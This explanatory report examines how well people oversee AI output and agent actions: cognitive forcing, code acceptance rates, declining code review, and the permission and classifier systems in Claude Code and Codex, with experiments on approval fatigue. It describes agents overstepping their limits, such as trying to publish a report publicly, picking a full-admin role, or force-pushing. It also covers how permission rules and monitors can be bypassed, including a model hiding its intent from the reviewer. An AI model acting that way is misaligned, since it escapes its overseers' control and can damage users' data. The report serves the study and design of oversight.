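Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. For each picture of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI, and others immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with its level of confidence. In the three forcing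 designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make a choice first and then decide whether to change it.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with forcing. Forcing raised the share of correct answers on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI got 49% right. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

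Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made almost no difference. Participants who had the AI picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, compared with 42% for people with no AI. Forcing would be more valuable where following a wrong answer does more harm than ignoring a right one.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences were too small to be statistically reliable. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses between designs by user satisfaction could easily pick the one that lets more errors through. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing tended to help people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't.

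Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that some work has found that forcing can make automation bias worse.

Cognitive forcing is also harder to design for long pieces of writing than for a choice of ingredient. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 214 people received AI-written plans and drafts for five office tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth had no extra questions.

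People who had looked for assumptions were the least likely to accept a faulty draft, and people who had considered the "what if" questions were the most likely. However, neither group differed reliably from people who had no questions. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than those who had no questions. The paper recommends the assumptions questions, but the evidence for them is weak because the two analyses gave opposite results. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

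Asking people to reconsider a decision after seeing the AI's answer doesn't guarantee that they will re-examine the evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists assessed mammograms before and after seeing the AI's output. Some of those who changed a rating said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. But when trainees changed only how confident they were, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. They may have felt reassured without looking at the image again.

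*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. This supports Cohoon's advice about quotations and links. A doctor can compare a sentence in a draft with the patient's own words in seconds, but a paragraph explaining why the AI wrote that sentence gives her more to read and nothing to check the sentence against.

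### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Companies often judge AI suggestions by their acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. GitHub includes it in the dashboard where businesses monitor their use of Copilot, its coding assistant. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* used data from early 2022 to compare many measures of use with programmers' survey answers. Acceptance rate was the best single predictor of how productive programmers felt, though the correlation was only 0.24. But acceptance rate is a poor guide to whether they judged the suggestions well.

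Suppose a programmer sees 100 suggestions in a day:

| What she does | Suggestions | Errors left in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects it | 70 | 0 |
| Accepts it, then deletes it | 9 | 0 |
| Accepts it, edits it and keeps it | 12 | 2 |
| Accepts it and keeps it unchanged | 9 | 3 |

The numbers are invented, but two of them are realistic. Copilot's acceptance rate in the 2022 data was 27%. And Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, who tracked 5,831 accepted completions, found that developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. (Their sample probably leans towards code that people went on to edit.)

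Her acceptance rate is 30%. Only 21 suggestions are still in the program at the end of the day, and 5 of those are wrong, so 16 helped. Her acceptance rate would be 30% even if none or all of the 21 were wrong.

Measuring how much accepted code is kept is better than measuring acceptance alone, but code can also be kept because nobody checked it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. A colleague who accepted the same 30 suggestions and never looked at them again would have the same acceptance rate and a better retention score, 30 against 21, because she wouldn't have found the nine she should have deleted.

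The acceptance rate also depends on which suggestions the software shows. If the tool had held back 40 of the programmer's 70 rejected suggestions, her rate would have risen from 30% to 50%, with no change to the finished program. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter of this kind. Before the model produced a suggestion, the filter used signals such as typing speed to predict whether the programmer would accept it. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but the rise doesn't show that the model's code got better or that anyone read it more carefully.

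*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted a larger share of earlier suggestions were more likely to accept new ones. A team's acceptance rate may therefore change because different people are using the tool.

These measurements come from code, where some errors show up quickly because the program won't run. Emails and clinical notes can't be tested this way. Acceptance counts are also less informative for them, because a simple count would record a drafted reply as accepted even if a doctor replaced everything except "Thank you for your message" before sending it.

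### When output doubles and review doesn't

In software teams, a second person often decides whether to accept a change. A developer proposes changes to a shared program in a pull request, and colleagues can comment on them before someone merges them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this process changed when AI began to write most of the code. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

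The company got there in ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. He and his colleagues estimate that each developer's own use of AI accounts for roughly a 1.5-fold increase, and they can't tell how much of the rest was due to AI. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change (removed it from the program) fell slightly.

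Meanwhile, the number of pull requests grew about twice as fast as the number of reviewers, so each reviewer had twice the load. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave twice as many approvals without a comment.

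The flat revert rate doesn't prove that much of the human review had been unnecessary. A revert happens only when someone notices a fault and removes the whole change instead of patching it, and less review means fewer chances to notice. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They also checked whether developers followed AI-authored changes with a bug fix more often than with a new feature in the next week or two, and found no difference. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't show whether the AI's code was sound, whether the automated reviewers caught the errors, or whether the errors are still there.

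In the study, pull requests written by AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The study therefore doesn't show that reviewers approved AI code without scrutiny. Their attention declined for all code, including code written by people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes that used AI, and to 46% for changes that didn't.

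*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI help were closed without explicit review. Reviewers approved AI-assisted work from contributors with little stake in the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than work from core members. The pattern was reversed for code written without AI.

The number of comments is an imperfect measure of a reviewer's care, because a silent approval looks the same in the records whether she read every line and had nothing to add or never opened the file. Some changes no longer get any approval from a person. The company that He and colleagues studied began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the study period. GitHub says that a Copilot review doesn't count towards a project's required approvals by default, but the project can change that setting.

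## How do AI agents ask permission before they act?

An agent that deletes mail or pays invoices can do harm before anyone reviews its work, so reviewing it afterwards, as with a pull request, is not enough. The agent's harness must determine whether to allow each tool call before it runs. The harness can apply a fixed rule, show a person an approval prompt, or use classifier review, in which a model allows or blocks the action in the person's place. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, combine all three.

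### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the inbox assistant requests the permanent deletion of 212 old messages, and its developer built it with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit that uses Claude Code's harness. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks a call in this order:

1. **Hooks.** These are small programs that the developer writes to inspect calls. A hook can refuse a call, but a call that it approves must still pass the next two checks.
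2. **Deny rules.** If one matches, the harness refuses the call, whatever the later settings would have allowed.
3. **Ask rules.** If one matches, the call skips ahead to step 6, even if an allow rule also covers it.
4. **The permission mode.** This is a general setting for the session. One mode approves almost everything that gets this far, and another sends calls to a classifier.
5. **Allow rules.** If one matches, the call goes ahead.
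6. **The prompt.** If nothing has settled the matter, the harness runs the developer's own code, which would normally ask the owner.

After a refusal, the model may propose another route, such as moving the messages to the bin.

Deny rules come before allow rules, so an owner can let the assistant manage her mail but forbid it to delete messages permanently. The documentation warns developers that a safety check written into step 6 never runs for calls that an earlier step has approved.

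Another weakness of rules is that they match the wording of a request rather than its effect. In Claude Code, a user can require approval for commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code. Anthropic warns that the rule misses the same command with an option inserted after "git". A rule against writing to a folder also doesn't stop a script that opens the files itself. Some harnesses therefore also use a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can reach. The operating system enforces these limits however the agent words its commands.

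### What a useful prompt shows

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A prompt that describes only the mechanics, such as "Click the OK button?", therefore leaves out what the person needs to know: the action's effect, its scope and whether she can reverse it. For the inbox, a better prompt would be "Permanently delete 212 messages from 38 senders, including 4 people you have written to? You will not be able to recover them." The full list should be one click away.

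To produce a prompt like that, the harness has to look up some facts first. Claude Code already does this for its classifier. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the harness checks whether there are any and passes the answer to the classifier. Before an upload of code, it checks whether the destination is public or private. If the classifier can't tell what certain forced deletions would remove, it blocks them until the command includes the exact location. A person approving these commands would need the same information.

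The facts behind a request can also change while the prompt is on the screen. If the search finds twenty new messages before the owner presses Allow, her approval should still cover only the 212 she saw.

Users also need to know what their answer approves. Some prompts in Claude Code offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves one command and also hands most later decisions to a classifier. Someone in a hurry could easily think it approves only that command.

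### When nobody answers

The owner may be asleep when a permission prompt appears. The safe rule is to treat no answer as a refusal, and Anthropic and OpenAI mostly follow it. When a developer runs Claude Code without a screen, for instance as part of an automated build, it refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for something else to approve it. Claude Code also refuses an action if the automated reviewer's server returns no verdict on it. Codex reports a reviewer's timeout separately from a refusal, with a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

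After a refusal, the agent should look for a safer route or give up on the step, but after a timeout it could reasonably ask again later. In either case, the inbox assistant could leave the 212 messages alone, carry on with the newsletters and put the question at the top of its report. Waiting for the owner to wake up would also be safe, but the assistant would get nothing done from midnight until then.

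Treating silence as consent is easier to defend for actions that are trivial to undo, as when Visual Studio Code keeps edits after a countdown. Actions that are harder to undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, need an explicit answer from the user.

### Five ways to involve a person

Approving every action is only one way to divide the work:

| Method | When the person comes in | What she sees | Main weakness |
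|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before every call that no rule covers | One operation | Many prompts, with little context |
| Plan approval | Once, before the work starts | The intended course of work | The work may depart from the plan |
| Approval of risky steps | Before a payment, login or deletion | One important operation | Someone must define "risky" in advance |
| Live watching | Throughout | The agent's steps as they happen | She has to react before a step finishes |
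| Handing back | At a step she completes herself | The form, draft or login page | She may not know how the agent got there |

Staufer and colleagues studied 30 products and found that three developer tools required explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments, and five products had a watch mode. Similar products differed widely. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, required approval for sensitive operations such as checkout, but Perplexity's Comet did not.

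The same product can also require approval in one setting and not in another. When a business builds an agent in HubSpot's Breeze, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. The business's staff might see prompts throughout testing but none once the agent is in use.

A plan gives the user more context for a decision than a prompt to approve one command. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves it. Before approving the plan, the user can correct it in a text editor or tell the agent to keep planning. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible,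 but plans may also need changes more often than single commands do, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a revision.

The first option on Claude Code's plan prompt approves the plan and starts the work in auto mode, so the user may see few prompts after that. Another option lets her review each edit. Shift+Tab normally switches the session to a different mode, but it approves the plan while the plan prompt is open, so a user trying to switch modes could approve the plan by accident.

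Amazon Bedrock, a service companies use to build their own agents, offers two ways to involve a user before an agent acts. With user confirmation, the user accepts or refuses the proposed action. With return of control, the user can also change its details or add information. If an agent prepares a $4,000 payment to a supplier for a $400 invoice, return of control lets the user correct the amount instead of just refusing the payment. Return of control takes more of the user's time, so it suits steps where the agent is likely to be nearly right, or where only the user has the missing information.

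Watching an agent as it works demands the most attention from users. Operator, an earlier browser agent from OpenAI, limited that demand by requiring active supervision only on sensitive sites such as email. It asked for confirmation before other actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Until 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running each command or changing each file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes two ways users avoided these prompts. They could set up a sandbox, which was safe but needed new configuration for each new capability, or turn off all prompts, which was unsafe in most situations. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March and meant it to be a middle ground between the two.

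In auto mode, the user's rules apply first. A narrow allow rule lets a command run without further review, a deny rule blocks it, and an explicit ask rule makes the harness ask the user. The harness then approves most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a separate model that checks each action before it runs.

Allow rules can be so broad that they would leave the classifier nothing to check. For example, a user who is tired of prompts may have allowed every command that starts Python, a programming language, and a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. Auto mode suspends such rules until the user leaves the mode, but keeps narrower ones, such as a rule that allows only a project's standard tests. Anthropic notes that even a narrow rule can let a destructive option through unchecked, and offers a setting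 that sends nearly all commands to the classifier but adds some delay.

The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. By default, it blocks the agent from mass-deleting data in cloud storage, changing live services, granting access rights and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. It also blocks the agent from operating Claude Code's own interface, where it could change its own permissions, and from launching another agent without approvals or a sandbox.

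Most of these blocks give way if the user has asked for exactly that action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which can overwrite colleagues' work in a shared project, but "force-push this branch" does. The classifier applies four tiers of rules:

- Hard denials block whatever the user has said.
- Soft denials block unless one of the next two tiers applies.
- Exceptions, written in advance, lift particular soft denials.
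- A specific request from the user lifts the remaining soft denials.

In auto mode, Claude Code has a built-in hard denial for data exfiltration, such as sending a company's code or passwords outside the company. A user who wants to send such data must leave auto mode or run the command herself. Claude Code handles the deletion of critical locations, such as a user's entire home folder, separately from the classifier, and no allow rule can approve it.

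Anthropic gives examples from its own offices. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both actions. Both tasks were legitimate, so if a permission prompt had shown only the command, the action might have looked like another step in the task.

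The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but in its usual form it does not receive the results of those calls. Text on a malicious web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a separate check scans incoming results for planted instructions. But the classifier also doesn't receive useful evidence from those results. For example, if the agent runs a command that shows a code repository is public, the classifier receives the command but not its output.

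If a user types "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. But Anthropic warns that compaction may remove the message, as seems to have happened to Summer Yue's instruction, and recommends a deny rule for users who want a guarantee.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. In a run with nobody present, the harness refuses the action and the agent keeps working.

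Besides removing permission prompts, auto mode pushes the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly depends on an answer. A misunderstanding that a question would have cleared up may therefore last until the work is finished, and the classifier won't catch it if every step is harmless.

### The change of default

Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). People who had already chosen another default kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on these plans for the classifier. It justified the new default with tests in which auto mode caught far more of the dangerous commands than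 people did, but it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Enterprise customers at first had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. But by late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode on every plan and cloud provider for people who use a recent version of Claude Code in a terminal or in Visual Studio Code. In organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, sessions start with manual approval instead. Any administrator can set a different default or turn auto mode off.

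On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would extend the change beyond programmers by making auto mode the default, from the following week, for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached their organisations. The published test results all concern Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about people who use Claude apps to handle documents or correspondence, because that work is different and carries different risks.

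### Codex and browser agents

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that an operating-system sandbox normally confines Codex to the current project, with network access off by default. Inside the sandbox, Codex can edit files and run routine commands without asking. When it needs to go beyond these limits, it requests approval, and Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

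*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 agent actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

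| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What usually passes without review | Reading, edits in the project folder, and actions under narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox already permits |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages, instructions and most tool calls, usually without results | A condensed transcript with relevant tool results, and the exact request |
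| After repeated refusals | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| In a browser | Allows sites the user has named; blocks actions that could send page content or passwords to another site | Reviews access to each new site |

Codex's reviewer can use more evidence, because it receives tool results and can look things up, but those results could contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead it. After a denial, the harness instructs the main agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The user can approve only one retry of the exact action that was denied, and the reviewer checks that retry too and may refuse it again.

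The companies also chose different defaults. As of September, OpenAI recommended manual approval for most tasks, and people who used Codex through the ChatGPT desktop app had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* adds that Auto-review doesn't replace every approval prompt. For example, the agent's requests to control another application on the computer still go to the user.

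Neither reviewer checks everything. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intent could make a harmful request look innocent, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks its actions.

Boundaries are harder to draw in a browser, which has no equivalent of a project folder. Both products rely on the website's identity instead, as the browser row of the table shows. In auto mode, Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, needs no prompt to open a page that the user named. Setting permissions by website is a sensible way to limit where data can go, but it doesn't distinguish reading a shop's returns policy from buying a television there. For purchases, a prompt at the checkout fits the risk better.

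### When is it worth asking?

A prompt is worth showing when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the interruption. A simple version of the rule is to ask if

*p* × *H* × *c* > *I*

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *H* is the size of the harm, *c* is the chance that the person catches it, and *I* is the cost of interrupting her. Suppose that each interruption costs the owner of the inbox 50 cents' worth of attention. The other figures here are invented too:

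| Action | *p* | *H* | *c* | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | 2% | $1 | 50% | $0.01 |
| Send a reply to a client | 2% | $200 | 50% | $2.00 |
| Delete 212 messages; the prompt gives only the number | 5% | $500 | 5% | $1.25 |
| Delete 212 messages; the prompt lists the senders | 5% | $500 | 40% | $10.00 |

The assistant should archive the newsletter without asking, because the owner can easily get it back, but it should ask about the rest. The last two rows concern the same deletion, but the better prompt is worth eight times as much because she is more likely to spot the landlord's notice among the promotions. If she were in a meeting and an interruption cost her $2, only the better prompt would still be worth showing.

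The rule also helps explain why companies are replacing prompts. Asking a person about all 720 of OpenAI's requests, at 50 cents each, would cost $360. If the seven denied requests were the only harmful ones, and people caught 13.6% of them, as they did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, they would catch about one. Asking every time would then save money only if a harmful action did more than about $380 of damage on average. A reviewer who caught all seven would lower that threshold to about $50. These figures come from different products and are only a rough guide.

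If a classifier screens actions before the person sees them and stops nine in ten harmful ones, the chance of harm in the remaining actions falls to about a tenth of what it was. This raises the threshold for asking about every remaining action to about $3,800, or possibly higher if people tend to miss the same harmful actions as the classifier. Prompts then make sense mainly for the few actions that could be very costly, such as payments and changes to live services.

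The rule treats each prompt separately, but prompts affect one another. If people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, a trivial question about a newsletter not only takes a few seconds to answer but also makes the owner less likely to catch a bad payment an hour later.

The problem is harder when a mistake would harm someone other than the user or the vendor. Permission requests interrupt the user, and the vendor may lose customers if its product interrupts too often. But if the assistant forwards a client's medical details to the wrong address, much of the harm falls on the client. A vendor that counted only its users' time and losses would set the threshold for asking too high.

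## Do people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them?

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the person refuses the harmful request, and refusal rates vary widely between studies. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, testers refused about one dangerous command in seven. In other tests, a third or more of the requests were harmful or out of bounds, and people shown ordinary prompts refused between 45% and about two-thirds of those requests.

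### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

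The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
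| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The gain was small partly because the testers did even worse on the commands that auto mode missed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 commands, but they refused only 6. Those commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. The experiment didn't test people who see only the cases the classifier is unsure about, and they might read those more carefully.

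Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts. Some of the drop could instead come from people who click quickly, since they get through more prompts and may make up more of the late group. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers who had answered only a few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

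### Would users do better on their own projects?

Anthropic commissioned the study and sells Claude Code to customers who prefer fewer interruptions. That is a reason to want a replication, though the company published the counts as well as the percentages.

The testers' unfamiliarity with the project is a bigger problem. A developer who sees a command that would erase her own company's database knows what the database is for and will have to explain its loss, while a paid tester in a disposable environment has neither that knowledge nor that worry. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The real rate for developers at work could well be higher than 13.6%, but nobody has measured it this way.

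The experiment also counted how many harmful actions testers caught, but not how many harmless ones they refused, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. Anthropic had published a false-alarm rate for the classifier earlier in the year, when it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees, but there is no matching figure for the testers.

The classifier's 89% depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. In the earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than an employee wanted. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. Many of these were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check.

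In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), the classifier took this as consent to a force push. Users can judge this better because they know what they meant. Anthropic therefore described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people do.

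### What users approve in ordinary work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported earlier in the year. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, though approving most prompts can also be the right decision.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 approval prompts are for harmful actions. A careful user refuses those 10, and another 20 because she would prefer a different method, so she approves 97%. A careless user who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but will probably catch none of the harmful actions. Like the acceptance rate for suggestions, the approval rate doesn't show how good the person's judgement was.

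Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence that they find them tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. 62% had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For those sessions, the relevant comparison is between a classifier and no review.

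*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, one agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Public reports describe only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often these problems lead to harm.

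Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access than approving destructive actions, the use of sensitive data or anything outside the task. Time pressure and trust in the agent also affected how closely they checked requests. Salerno and colleagues advise developers of agent tools not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. For example, a product that offers "don't ask again" after the tenth approval could get standing permission from a user who is approving out of tired habit.

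### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

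Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If users follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manual sessions will include more high-stakes work.

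The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, which tend to run longer. These rates are invented, and Anthropic's article doesn't give the real ones. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 of the 1,000 flagged manual sessions would contain serious harm, compared with 72 of the 3,000 flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then look safer among flagged sessions while causing slightly more harm overall. The comparison shows that manual approval often failed to prevent serious harm, but not how much safer auto mode is.

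### Why plans may get more scrutiny

Requests for revisions probably account for part of the gap between the rejection rates for plans (39%) and action prompts (3%).

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, suggest another reason. They interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers put effort into plans because a mistake takes less work to correct before the agent has written any code. They questioned the agent's choices, specified the approach they wanted and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves. But they rarely watched the agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly skimmed.

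Plans may also be easier to judge than individual actions, though the interviews didn't compare the two directly. Users see a plan when they are already thinking about the task, and they have opinions about what it covers. A request to approve an action interrupts whatever they have moved on to and concerns a technical step.

Neither the interviews nor the 39% figure shows that people catch dangerous steps in plans. Anthropic planted its dangerous commands only in action prompts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent then did, and relied on it instead of reviewing more closely. Reading the plan carefully offers little protection if the agent departs from it.

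### Experiments in which people caught more

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry on tasks closer to the inbox example. In a simulated day of email, calendar and travel arrangements, an agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request.

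Approval rates varied widely by action. Only 21% of people allowed the agent to post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88% allowed it to call the airport to confirm a flight. Many real users would want that call, so some of these approvals were reasonable and the 59.6% doesn't measure vigilance alone.

Another group in Yan's study first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of them. When prompted, they approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions, compared with 40% in the group that had set no rules. Overall, they blocked fewer of these actions but reported feeling about as much in control. Choosing "ask" gives people little protection if they then approve most requests. Yan can't say why this group approved more, and recruited some of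 its members later, without random assignment.

The content of the approval prompt matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step doesn't reveal that the file contains raw invoice rows.

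Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four designs:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

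Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the relevant facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the range of plausible results included zero effect. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description, which would add up over a day.

A browser game in which players approved or blocked AI agent commands under time pressure produced similar results. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players missed about a third of the threats over some 40,000 plays and often blocked safe commands. They most often missed a familiar command that ran a malicious script, even though the script's contents appeared in the history just above the prompt.

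These results are much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, probably in part because harmful requests were more common. They made up half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues and about a third in the game, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. People who have just seen suspicious requests have a reason to read the next one. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they call for experiments that vary how often violations occur.

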